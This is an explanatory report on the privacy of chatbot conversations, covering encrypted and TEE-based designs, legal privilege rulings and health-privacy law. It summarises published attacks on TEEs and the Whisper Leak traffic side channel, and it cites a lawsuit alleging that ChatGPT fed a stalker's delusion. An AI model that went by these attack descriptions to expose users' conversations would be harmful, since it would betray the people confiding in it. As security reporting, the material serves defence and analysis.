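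Meta wanted to offer AI summaries of WhatsApp messages between people, which were already end-to-end encrypted. Its Private Processing system generates the summaries in trusted execution environments (TEEs), so Meta doesn't need to see the messages. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reports that its pre-launch audit found several flaws that broke the system's privacy, and that Meta has patched them all. Meta makes a similar privacy promise for whole conversations with its chatbot in Incognito Chat.

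Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched the AI assistant Lumo in July 2025. Lumo encrypts saved chats with a key that Proton doesn't have. But Proton's servers have to decrypt each new message to answer it, and the company asks users to trust that it keeps no logs. At launch, Lumo ran open models small enough for Proton to host itself, and these were less capable than the best models from OpenAI or Google.

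Confer comes closest to a private version of ChatGPT. Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, designed it so that neither he, the police nor an intruder can read users' conversations (Goodin, 2026, *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*). It generates answers inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and encrypts stored data. All of its software is open source, including the model. Confer digitally signs each release and records it in a public log (aarghh, *Confer*). Windows users need a separate program to log in, and Linux support is limited.

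Marlinspike has also agreed to help Meta build Confer's technology into Meta AI. In *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*, the security engineer Muffett quotes him as saying this will combine private chat with the most capable models, which suggests he sees Confer's open models as a limitation. The integration is still only planned, so users can't yet rely on it for protection.

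ChatGPT holds far more personal conversations than Lumo or Confer. In August 2025 Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI was "very serious" about encryption and would probably start with temporary chats, but he gave no date (Axios, *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats*, 2025). That November OpenAI put "client-side encryption" on its long-term roadmap (Privacy Guides, *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT*, 2025). As of December 2026, it does not appear to have released the feature for ordinary accounts.

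### Attacks on the protected systems

#### Flaws in the software

An attacker who finds a mistake in the software inside a TEE can read whatever that software can read. The intruder at NEAR AI could have read live requests in confidential mode this way. Apple tries to limit such attacks by restarting the shared model software often and keeping the attested keys on a separate virtual machine that receives nothing from outside.

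Attestation can also check too little. If the fingerprint covers a program but not the settings file it loads, an insider could change the settings without changing the fingerprint. Trail of Bits concluded from the WhatsApp audit that any input the fingerprint leaves out can become a vulnerability. The audit also shows that such flaws can be fixed. Meta paid outsiders to look for them before users depended on the system.

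#### Physical access to the server

In autumn 2025, several groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server may be able to defeat its TEE. They placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. One board, Battering RAM, cost about $50 and worked on an older type of memory. Another attack, TEE.fail, used equipment costing under $1,000, worked on current memory, and extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker could run altered software and send users' phones a valid signature for the original version. The researchers showed that TEE.fail could also undermine Nvidia's confidential mode.

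Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs were never meant to withstand such physical attacks, and they did not promise a fix. A full repair would probably need new hardware. A remote criminal would need help from someone in the data centre to use the attack, so TEEs still protect against thefts like the one at Vastaamo. They protect less well against the provider, its hosting company, or a government that can enter the building.

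Apple says it doesn't rely on TEEs alone for this reason. It also designs Private Cloud Compute so that nobody can steer a chosen user's requests to a particular server. As an invented example, suppose an attacker secretly controls one server in 10,000 and the system picks a server at random for each request. Someone who sends 500 requests in a year has about a 5% chance that even one reaches the bad server:

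1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^500 ≈ 0.05

The attacker would still collect one in 10,000 of all requests, which could be a lot of text on a popular service. But he could not use the server to target a particular person, such as a politician or his former wife.

#### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides what a message contains but usually not how long it is. Chatbots send their answers in small packets, a few words at a time. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers published Whisper Leak, an attack that uses the pattern of packet sizes and timing to guess what a conversation is about.

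Researchers collected encrypted traffic from questions about a sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and from questions on unrelated subjects. They trained software to tell the two apart for 28 models from major providers, and for many of the models it did so almost perfectly. In a harder test, with one conversation on the topic for every 10,000 others, the software missed most of the target conversations for many models, but everything it flagged was on the topic.

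An internet company, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could collect this traffic without breaking into anything. The attack can detect only topics the attacker has prepared for, and it doesn't reveal the words. Knowing the topic could still be enough for police in a country that punishes abortion or sex between men. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI responded by adding protections, such as random text of varying length that disguises the size of each packet. A TEE doesn't prevent this attack, so its designers need to add the same kind of padding.

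### What encryption never covers

None of the four designs stops a partner who picks up the user's unlocked phone from reading the chats, unless the app also asks for a password or deletes them. A thief with a stolen session may also be able to read them, although encrypted storage can stop him if the key stays on the victim's device. Infostealers on that device can copy the text after it is decrypted.

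Text also leaves the protected area when the chatbot uses an outside service. If a user asks for a women's shelter near her new address, the system may send the address to a search engine or map service, which can keep it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* lists persistent memory, outside tools, account history and human safety review as places where the provider may regain access. It also warns that a company could later weaken a voluntary safeguard for business reasons or under government pressure. Remote attestation would make such a change visible in the software log, but most users would never check the log.

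Encrypting conversations usually still leaves the provider with its customers' names and billing details, which may be enough for a swatting threat. But encryption can protect the conversations themselves from lawyers and police as well as thieves, because a provider can't hand over text it can't read.

### When the provider cannot see a threat

The main objection to these designs is that a provider that can't read conversations also can't notice that someone is planning a murder. Muffett predicted that private Meta AI chats would cause a "safety regulatory meltdown". In 2026, two people in Florida were arrested after AI companies reported their chats.

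#### The threats against a former girlfriend

A 25-year-old financial analyst in Palm Beach County began writing to ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026. He later described waiting for his former girlfriend outside her gym with flowers, and shooting her and then himself if she refused to take him back. He told ChatGPT that she did not know about these threats. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations and passed them to human reviewers, who reported him to the FBI, according to 凤凰网's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the arrest warrant.

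Citing court papers, CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* reports that the man claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, and to be tracking his ex-girlfriend's schedule. His lawyer later said he owned no guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

The sheriff's office received two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. An officer who read them saw signs of rehearsal and planning, not just vague venting, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). Detectives compared the messages with harassing texts the woman had saved and arrested him on 29 May, about six days after the FBI passed on the logs.

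On 13 August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and using a phone to commit a crime. He received eight years' probation, including two with an electronic monitor, and no prison sentence. Under the plea deal, the court withheld a formal finding of guilt, so he has no felony conviction, although some headlines say the court convicted him.

This is a strong argument for letting providers read chats. The woman had been afraid enough to break up with him by phone, but she could not have known about the plan for the gym. End-to-end encryption would have hidden that plan from OpenAI. We can't tell from this case whether he would have carried it out, and his texts to her might have justified an arrest if she had taken them to the police earlier.

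#### The threat against a sheriff's office

On 26 September 2026 a woman in Bonita Springs allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she mentioned a new gun. According to the arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's systems flagged the messages and its reviewers told the police. Deputies detained her at home without a struggle, and on 30 September prosecutors filed a felony charge for a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism. The sheriff said she had told him that she used AI like a "diary".

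Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that no court had yet tested the allegation when her case became public in early October, and that Anthropic had not confirmed the arrest report's account. The published reports mention no threat outside the chat. It is therefore hard to tell whether Anthropic prevented a shooting or exposed someone to a criminal charge for writing down an angry thought.

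The companies' rules make both possible. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to people or property, a broader standard than the danger of death or serious injury in its rules for emergency police requests. According to Tom's Hardware, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), Anthropic's report on government requests lists no emergency requests for the second half of 2025, but it doesn't count referrals the company makes on its own. Without those figures, outsiders can't compare useful warnings with false alarms.

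#### Threats that a company saw and did not report

A company that reads a conversation won't necessarily act on it. According to *Deaths linked to chatbots*, OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account over posts about gun violence months before the February 2026 shooting that killed eight people.

A woman in California is suing OpenAI over a stalker whose account its software had flagged for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her allegation that a safety team reviewed the account the next day. The account included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. She says OpenAI neither suspended his access nor warned those people. If she is right, OpenAI already had the access it needed to act, and encryption would have made no difference to her.

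### Safety checks without a human reader

The provider of an encrypted messaging service can still learn of threats because recipients can report them. In a chatbot conversation, the only person present may be the one making the threat. In that case, any warning has to come from software that can read the text, either on the phone or in the trusted execution environment (TEE).

#### Responding inside the conversation

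The model already processes every message, so it can refuse to help with an attack or urge a suicidal user to call a crisis line without showing the text to staff. This matters most for suicide risk, which is far too common for human review. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, so the 0.15% who show signs of suicidal planning would be about 1.35 million people.

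OpenAI writes that the warning signs can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversations. It uses a short safety summary to carry the relevant context forward in rare, high-risk situations. A private system could keep such a summary on the user's phone, but a partner who found it would learn a great deal from reading very little.

ChatGPT can also alert someone the user has chosen. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT for Context-Aware Safety in Sensitive Talks* says OpenAI launched this feature, Trusted Contact, on 7 May 2026. An encrypted app could send the same alert without telling the provider anything about the conversation. Such alerts rely on the user to choose well and keep the choice up to date, since a husband chosen as the contact may later become a violent ex-husband. They are also unlikely to stop someone planning a murder, who has no reason to sign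 up.

#### Sending only a warning to the provider

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for business customers whose prompts it promises not to keep. Automated checks look for misuse and return limited signals to the company without revealing the text, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*. The text stays on the customer's servers or, in a version still in development, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI may keep for staff to review.

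By contrast, Anthropic announced that month that it would keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the company calling this essential for detecting sophisticated attacks "that span multiple requests". Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule and admitted that it could hurt the business, so it probably believes the argument. But the argument concerns detecting attacks, so it is a weaker reason to keep a conversation about a marriage.

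Warnings that don't include the conversation's text are hard to act on because nearly all of them would be wrong. As an invented example, suppose one in 100,000 of 900 million users is planning serious violence, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 8,100 people who are planning violence and about 900,000 who are not.

| | People | Flagged |
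|---|---|---|
| Planning violence | 9,000 | 8,100 |
| Everyone else | About 900 million | About 900,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct. Police could not visit the 900,000 innocent people flagged, many of whom would presumably be novelists or people who were joking. Someone would have to read the flagged conversations first, which requires unencrypted text.

Under its encryption plan, OpenAI promises messages that even it can't read, but also says that serious risks, such as threats to someone's life, may go to a small, vetted team. It can do both only if software decides which conversations to release, and users then need to know what the software looks for. Publishing the exact rules would help dangerous people avoid detection, but if the rules were secret, the company could add new topics without users noticing, either by choice or under government pressure.

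Checks on the phone raise the same worry. In 2021 Apple proposed having iPhones check photographs against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them. Security researchers objected that governments could demand additions to the list, and Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. A check for violent intentions would be easier to abuse, because the software would have to interpret what someone meant instead of matching a known picture. A determined user could also avoid it by altering the app or running an open model on their own computer.

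A second automated check before any text leaves the TEE would reduce the number of conversations released. If it kept 90% of the correct flags in the example and removed 99% of the wrong ones, reviewers would receive about 16,000 conversations, about 45% of them from people planning violence. This estimate is optimistic, because two models often make the same mistakes. But even if reviewers received ten times as many conversations, the company would be reading those of about one user in 5,500, and an intruder who broke into the review system would find only those conversations.

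## Legal privilege for AI conversations

Most chatbot companies can read their users' conversations, so a court can order them to hand over the text. An *evidentiary privilege* would limit such orders by keeping certain confidential communications out of legal proceedings, even when they are relevant and true. In the United States, a privilege covers what people tell their lawyer or psychotherapist. Sam Altman wants a similar privilege for what people tell an AI.

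A privilege binds judges, lawyers and the parties to a case, so it directly affects only compelled disclosure and does not prevent theft. Vastaamo's therapists had a professional duty of confidentiality, but the extortionist still obtained their notes.

### What a privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege covers a conversation between a client and a lawyer if the client keeps it confidential and its purpose is legal advice. It sometimes also covers people who help the client or lawyer, such as interpreters. The privilege belongs to the client, so the lawyer can't waive it without the client's permission.

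Attorney-client privilege protects what the client told the lawyer, but not other records of the same facts. In *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, the law professors Roth and Wexler give the example of a client who tells his lawyer that he robbed a bank, then writes the same thing in his diary. Prosecutors can't make the lawyer repeat the confession, but they can use the diary if they find it in a search.

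The US Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapist privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). A police officer had shot a man dead, and lawyers for the man's estate wanted notes from the officer's counselling sessions with a licensed social worker. The Court held that the sessions were privileged. According to Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, the Court relied on the existence of such a privilege in nearly every state and on clinicians' agreement that treatment depends on confidentiality.

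Patients who sue for serious emotional harm can lose this protection. American courts often let the other side see at least some of their therapy records, because these patients have made their mental health part of the case. A chatbot privilege modelled on *Jaffee* would probably have the same gap.

### Chat histories as evidence

The Washington Post article *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) identified 12 court cases from the past two years that cited chatbot logs. This count is a minimum because it came from a search of public records and local news. Police and civil litigants also don't have to present everything they collect. OpenAI reported disclosing data from more than 80 accounts to government agencies in the second half of 2025, which is a tiny share of its users but over four times as many accounts as a year earlier.

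In one of the 12 cases, a teenager identified in court papers as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their apps had caused him years of addiction and mental-health problems. Defence lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the public record, including one in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about money and happiness. R.K.C.'s lawyers later settled with three of the companies and dropped the claim against Meta. One of his lawyers said the chats did not affect the outcome. A privilege like the one for therapy might not have helped R.K.C., because he was suing over his mental health.

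Investigators often get the chats from the user. A Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 parked cars let police search his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT on the night of the damage whether anyone could know it was him. He pleaded guilty and received five years' probation. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that most people agree to such searches.

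In a Michigan lawsuit, a tyre salesman's lawyer offered a full search of his client's devices to show that the salesman had nothing to hide. The salesman's former employer found that he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. The judge awarded the employer some of its legal fees.

Chat logs also turn up in large commercial cases. *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* (Felz and Seremetis, 2026) describes a Delaware court's finding that a gaming company's chief executive had followed ChatGPT's guidance in breaching a $500 million acquisition agreement.

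### What judges have ruled

#### A defendant who planned his defence with Claude

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. When FBI agents arrested him that November, they searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because they contained things he had learned from counsel, and because he had written them to talk to counsel and had then shared them with counsel.

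Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege on three grounds:

1. Claude is not a lawyer. This alone was enough to defeat the claim.
2. The conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, trained on them, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.
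3. Heppner did not use Claude to obtain legal advice. Rakoff thought this was a closer question. But because the lawyers had not told Heppner to use Claude, what counted was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any.

Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege. More than a dozen large American law firms have since advised clients on how to use AI more safely, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers should alert clients that AI prompts can be used in court*. One firm put a warning in its contract with a client.

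Heppner also claimed *work-product protection*, which keeps the other side from obtaining material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that this protection exists to safeguard lawyers' thinking, and that Heppner had acted on his own. Heppner was convicted at trial in May 2026 of securities fraud, wire fraud and other charges.

Part of Rakoff's reasoning would apply to therapy-like chats, though the case did not concern them. He wrote, quoting Robbins, that all recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", which he thought could not exist between a user and Claude. Other judges don't have to follow him, but one who agreed would presumably reject a claim that a conversation about suicide was privileged, however much it resembled counselling.

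His confidentiality ground depends more on the product. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists questions the ruling leaves open, such as whether a non-public tool or another company's privacy policy would change the result. A chatbot whose conversations the provider can't read would be a good test of that ground, though it still wouldn't be a lawyer or a therapist.

#### People who represent themselves

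Rakoff announced his decision in court on 10 February 2026. The same day, Patti (2026), a magistrate judge in Michigan, ruled in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that Sohyon Warner, who was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer, could keep her AI use private. Gilbarco had demanded all documents about her use of AI in the lawsuit. Patti held that people who represent themselves can claim work-product protection, and that they lose it only by disclosing the material to their opponent or in a way likely to reach their opponent. He reasoned that using ChatGPT did neither because AI programs "are tools, not persons".

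In the same order, Patti required Warner to sign releases for records held by two therapists and a doctor. Warner said she had already signed them for a previous lawyer, so Patti did not have to decide a dispute over the psychotherapist privilege. The order still shows that work-product protection has little to do with how intimate the material is, since Warner could withhold what she had asked ChatGPT about her lawsuit but had to release her therapy records.

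A case closer to personal advice is *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, in which Archie Morgan, also without a lawyer, was suing his former employer for discrimination. The company wanted to know which AI tool he had used on its confidential documents. Dominguez Braswell (2026), a Colorado magistrate judge, held that Morgan could claim work-product protection for his AI use but had to name the tool, because he had not shown how its name would reveal his strategy. She distinguished Heppner's case because it was criminal and because Heppner had acted separately from his lawyer.

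She also thought users could reasonably expect some privacy even when a company stores their words, because email passes through other companies too, and chatbots "simulate empathy, foster trust", which leads people to disclose more. A lawyer arguing to protect therapy-like chats could quote this reasoning, but it has limited force. Roth and Wexler point out that her work-product ruling was arguably unnecessary, since the company had asked only for the tool's name. Someone who asks a chatbot about loneliness, with no lawsuit in view, has also prepared nothing for litigation.

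Other courts have since taken a similar approach. In June 2026, a New York state court cancelled a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's prompts about his case (Gregg and Clinton, *AI Discovery After Heppner*, 2026). A Texas judge read the ChatGPT conversations that a company had withheld and rejected the argument that a non-lawyer automatically gives up work-product protection by sharing information with ChatGPT (Foley & Lardner, *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026).

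#### A warrant for OpenAI's copy

In *United States v. Kim*, prosecutors sought the defendant's ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI. Richard Kim, the former head of Zero Edge, is charged with defrauding the company's investors. His lawyers objected on 15 June 2026 that the demand was too broad and would reveal privileged communications. The judge told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled, according to *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* (Lee, 2026). The court denied Kim's challenge a week later.

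Roth and Wexler cite this as an example of a general rule that a privilege does not stop investigators from seizing material with a valid warrant. The government can therefore get a copy of the conversations before anyone has decided whether they are privileged. The defendant can still argue afterwards about what investigators may read, and a court may appoint someone to remove privileged items first. Losing the challenge doesn't mean that Kim's chats were unprivileged, and the ruling does not settle how courts should treat therapy-like chats.

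### Whether AI conversations should be privileged

#### The comparison with doctors and lawyers

In June 2025, while OpenAI was under orders to preserve deleted chats for The New York Times' lawsuit, Altman wrote that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". He argued that society protects those conversations because society benefits when people can speak freely about their health and legal problems. People now take the same problems to chatbots, so he thinks conversations with chatbots need the same protection.

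This argument is strongest for people who can't afford a professional. A man who tells a therapist about his drinking may be able to keep the notes out of a custody case, but one who can only afford to tell ChatGPT probably can't keep that conversation out. Altman also has a business interest in a privilege, since it would have given OpenAI another reason to refuse the newspapers' demands.

Robbins replies that the law protects certain relationships, and that a chatbot doesn't have one with its user. In his account, every recognised privilege has four elements: a trusting human relationship, a recipient with an enforceable duty of secrecy, a protected purpose, and a public benefit large enough to outweigh the lost evidence. A therapist who reveals what a patient told her can lose her licence, whereas an AI company's promise of privacy is usually a contract that the company can rewrite. He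 also notes that courts don't treat diaries as privileged, even though a diary can be just as intimate as a chat.

Robbins also worries about a kind of abuse he calls laundering. For example, an executive could paste an incriminating memo into a chatbot, ask for comments, and then claim that the exchange was privileged.

Robbins questions whether a privilege would benefit the public, arguing that nobody has shown that fear of the courts stops people from using chatbots, and that users already disclose sensitive things without a privilege. One traditional defence of the attorney-client privilege is that courts lose little evidence because of it, since clients wouldn't have made damaging statements without it. Chatbot users make such statements anyway, so a new privilege would take away evidence that courts can now use.

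Self-censorship is hard to measure because there is no log of what people chose not to say. Others may confide only because they don't know the risk. One of R.K.C.'s lawyers said that a 15-year-old types things into a chatbot without realising that they could end up in a defence expert's report. If cases like R.K.C.'s become well known, more users may start to censor themselves.

Robbins would prefer laws that limit what providers keep and how they use it, require secure storage, and let judges supervise access in serious cases. Such laws would protect better against theft than a privilege would, because providers would hold less text that could be stolen. A privilege would better protect a wife whose husband's lawyer asks for her chats, since without one a judge could still order her to produce the relevant ones. The judge could read them privately first, black out parts, or restrict who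 sees them.

#### Conversations that existing law may already cover

Roth and Wexler think courts should start with existing privileges. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended the attorney-client privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs, much as an interpreter would. The test was whether the helper was "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the consultation. Roth and Wexler argue that it doesn't matter whether the lawyer or the client brought in the helper, because courts have protected clients who brought their own interpreters.

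On this view, a woman who uses a chatbot to turn a confused account of abuse into a timeline for her lawyer could have a good claim to privilege. The company's use of her prompts for training would not necessarily defeat it, because the test is whether she took reasonable steps to keep them confidential. Roth and Wexler also think Rakoff was wrong about work product, since the federal rules protect documents made by a party as well as by a lawyer. They accept that Heppner might have lost anyway, because he might not have been able to show that he needed Claude.

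Robbins reads *Kovel* more narrowly. The accountant in that case was helping the lawyer do legal work, but a client who uses a public chatbot alone is not talking to anyone who works for the lawyer. Some courts also require the third party's involvement to be nearly necessary, not just convenient, which would exclude much ordinary chatbot use.

Even if Roth and Wexler are right, their argument covers only a small part of personal advice. The woman's timeline might be privileged, but her months of earlier conversations about whether to leave probably would not be, because no lawyer was involved. A patient could argue by analogy that notes written with a chatbot for the next therapy session fall under the psychotherapist privilege, but none of these rulings tests that argument.

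#### Technical barriers

The International Center for Law & Economics expects trusted execution environments, and other designs that keep the provider from reading conversations, to protect users sooner than a new privilege would, because they need no change in the law. The centre acknowledges that investigators could still obtain a copy from the user's device, and the recent cases show that they often look there.

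| Whose chats | How others got or sought them | Could encryption from the provider have stopped this? |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri student | He let police search his phone | No |
| Michigan tyre salesman | His lawyer offered a search of his devices | No |
| Bradley Heppner | FBI agents seized documents from his home | No |
| Richard Kim | Warrant to OpenAI | Yes, if OpenAI had no key |
| Self-represented New York defendant | Subpoena to OpenAI, which the court cancelled | Yes, if OpenAI had no key |

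These are the cases with a clear published account of where the chats were, so the proportions mean little. But the cases show that encryption and privilege protect against different things. Encryption can block a warrant served on the provider. A privilege failed to do that for Kim. A privilege could have kept the contents of Heppner's documents from the prosecutors, even though agents had found the documents in his home.

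### What a law would have to settle

#### Which conversations

A privilege for every AI conversation would cover recipes and business plans, and keep a great deal of evidence out of court. A narrower law might cover only health, legal and emotional advice, but people mix these with other topics. Companies could offer a "therapy mode" whose contents are privileged. Robbins calls such labels brittle, because users could relabel anything they wanted to hide. Many people would also forget to switch it on, just as early testers of ChatGPT's health feature mostly asked their health questions outside it.

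The law would also have to cover information the chatbot stores separately from the conversation. If a conversation about a miscarriage were privileged but the memory ChatGPT made from it were not, the opposing party could request the memory instead.

#### Who may claim it or give it up

The International Center for Law & Economics assumes that the privilege would belong to the user, but asks whether the provider should have to assert it on the user's behalf. The provider probably should, at least until the user can respond, because when lawyers ask a company for millions of conversations at once, most of the people who wrote them will never hear about the request.

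Letting the provider claim the privilege for its own benefit would be a mistake. After a user's suicide, for example, the company would have a reason to keep the conversations from a family that wanted to sue. If an AI privilege survived the user's death, as attorney-client privilege does, the user's estate would need the power to waive it. The people a user describes would normally have no say in whether a conversation is released, so a husband could not prevent his wife from releasing one about him.

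Users might also waive the privilege by accident, for example by sending a friend a link to a chat. A theft should not count as a waiver, because the user didn't choose to disclose anything. Courts generally don't treat a lawyer's unauthorised disclosure as the client's waiver, and they could apply the same principle to a hacked provider. If they did, a woman's former husband could still download her stolen chats and show them to her family, but could not use them against her in a custody hearing.

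#### Danger and crime

Attorney-client privilege covers confessions to past crimes but not requests for help with a future crime or fraud. A single chatbot conversation may contain both. ABC 17 News describes a murder case in which the defendant allegedly asked ChatGPT, "How would they find out". A judge would have to decide whether a question like that is a confession or a request for help in hiding a crime. Roth and Wexler think questions about concealing a crime should stay available to the courts.

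Many US states require or allow therapists to warn a person whom a patient has threatened. A privilege for AI conversations would govern their use as evidence, so it would not by itself stop OpenAI from reporting a user's threats to the FBI. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to add a duty of secrecy for providers, with an exception for serious danger, and whether prosecutors could use the reported messages at trial. Copying the therapy rules would not settle the second question, because American courts disagree about whether a therapist who has given a warning may testify against the patient.

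#### Training and advertising

The International Center for Law & Economics suggests that a credible privilege might require companies to be technically unable, or legally forbidden, to look at protected conversations. It would be odd if a provider could use a conversation about someone's debts to choose advertisements when a court could not see it.

The order in Morgan's case shows what such a condition could look like. Dominguez Braswell barred both sides from putting confidential documents into an AI tool unless the contract prohibited the provider from training on them, limited sharing to companies needed to deliver the service, and let the user have the data deleted. She recognised that this would exclude most free and cheap tools and would hurt people without lawyers most. A privilege that depended on similar contracts would protect a bank's employees but not a teenager with a free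 account. A law that imposed the same limits directly on providers would avoid this, though companies might pass on the cost.

### Bills and other countries

No statute defined an AI privilege when Robbins wrote in November 2025. Some later bills, such as New Jersey's A5607, deal with companies' use of chats rather than privilege. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a proposal to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems. Such a ban would not, by itself, stop a court from ordering the disclosure of a conversation.

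Federal courts can also recognise new privileges, as the Supreme Court did in *Jaffee*, and Roth and Wexler note that any federal district judge could do the same for AI. Laura Abelson, an evidence scholar at Southern Methodist University, told the Post that courts were very unlikely to recognise an AI privilege while the field remained unregulated. Robbins would allow legislatures to experiment with narrow protections for therapeutic uses, but does not want courts to create any.

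Europe's GDPR creates no privilege for AI conversations, according to Robbins. English law protects legal advice but has no general privilege for doctors or therapists, so treating a chatbot like a therapist would not keep its logs out of court. Canadian judges decide case by case whether therapy records are privileged, and can order partial disclosure. That approach might suit chat logs, which often contain a few sensitive passages among harmless ones, but users couldn't know in advance what a judge would protect.

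### The effect on leaks

A privilege could prevent some copying of conversations. If conversations about health and relationships had been privileged in 2025, the news organisations suing OpenAI would have had a harder time getting 20 million logs, and fewer lawyers and experts would now hold private text that someone could steal. But courts might still order a provider to preserve conversations while the parties argued about which were privileged. Somebody can also have to read the conversations to settle that argument, as the judge did in Texas.

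A privilege might also encourage people to tell chatbots more. That would help those who need advice and are afraid to ask for it, but it would give thieves more to steal. As an invented example, suppose court orders cause 10% of harmful disclosures and thefts and accidents cause the other 90%. A perfect privilege would remove the 10%. If people then confided 11% more, the extra harm from thefts and accidents would cancel the gain:

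0.90 × 1.11 ≈ 1.00

Nobody knows the real percentages. KFF's poll found that many people already share medical information with AI tools despite worrying about privacy, so the increase in confiding might be small. Marketing could make a bigger difference than the law itself. Robbins warns that companies might advertise a "confidential therapist", which users could easily take to mean that nobody else could ever read their conversations.

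Lawmakers could reduce this risk by granting the privilege only to conversations that the provider can't read. Companies would then have a reason to build safer systems, and people would confide more only where a break-in at the provider would expose less. The International Center for Law & Economics makes the related argument that verifiable limits on access could strengthen the case for narrow legal protection. However, ordinary ChatGPT conversations would not qualify today, so most of the people Altman says he wants to protect would have no privilege until OpenAI changed its product.

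## What providers owe users before and after a breach

Security and breach-notice laws can require a provider to protect its database and warn users after a theft, which a legal privilege does not do. In the United States, a company's duties depend on who it is and what kind of information it lost, so the same sentence written by a user can have strong protection at one company and almost none at another.

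### The same confession in three places

Suppose a woman tells her therapist, a mood-tracking app and ChatGPT that she has bipolar disorder and is having an affair.

| Law | Therapist | Mood-tracking app | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | Usually applies | Applies only if the app works for a clinic or insurer | Does not apply to her own account |
| Federal health breach rule | Does not apply if HIPAA does | Usually applies | Unclear |
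| State consumer-health laws | Mostly exempt | Apply in a few states | Apply in a few states, to the health part |
| Europe's GDPR | Applies | Applies | Applies |

HIPAA covers health insurers, the clearinghouses that process their data, and providers who carry out certain transactions electronically, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026). It also covers contractors that handle patient data for any of these groups. A therapist who takes only cash may therefore not be covered. Those who are covered must safeguard patients' information and tell patients about a breach within 60 days. Psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps separate from the main file get extra protection against disclosure.

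Whether HIPAA protects health information depends on who holds it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* gives the example of a prescription list, which HIPAA protects at the pharmacy but not in the app where the patient looked for a coupon. Hospital records also lose this protection when a patient connects them to ChatGPT, because OpenAI is neither a healthcare provider nor a contractor for one (JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI*). CyberScoop reports that Anthropic advertises "HIPAA-ready infrastructure" for its healthcare product. This infrastructure may help a hospital comply with HIPAA, but it does not bring a patient's personal account under the law.

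The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) *Health Breach Notification Rule* covers some companies that HIPAA does not. It applies to electronic health records that can draw information from several sources and that the individual mainly controls. A mood tracker that also reads sleep data from a watch would probably qualify, and ChatGPT's health feature, which imports hospital and Apple Health data, might too.

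An ordinary ChatGPT conversation is harder to classify. The service must relate "more than tangentially" to health, according to a summary by AHIMA, an association for health-records professionals. ChatGPT answers many health questions, but most of its use is unrelated to health. No court appears to have decided whether it meets this standard.

Healthcare Dive lists Connecticut, Maryland, Nevada and Washington as states with consumer-health privacy laws. Washington's law requires reasonable security and lets people sue. But an affair is not a health condition, so these laws would normally protect only the health information the woman gave the app or ChatGPT.

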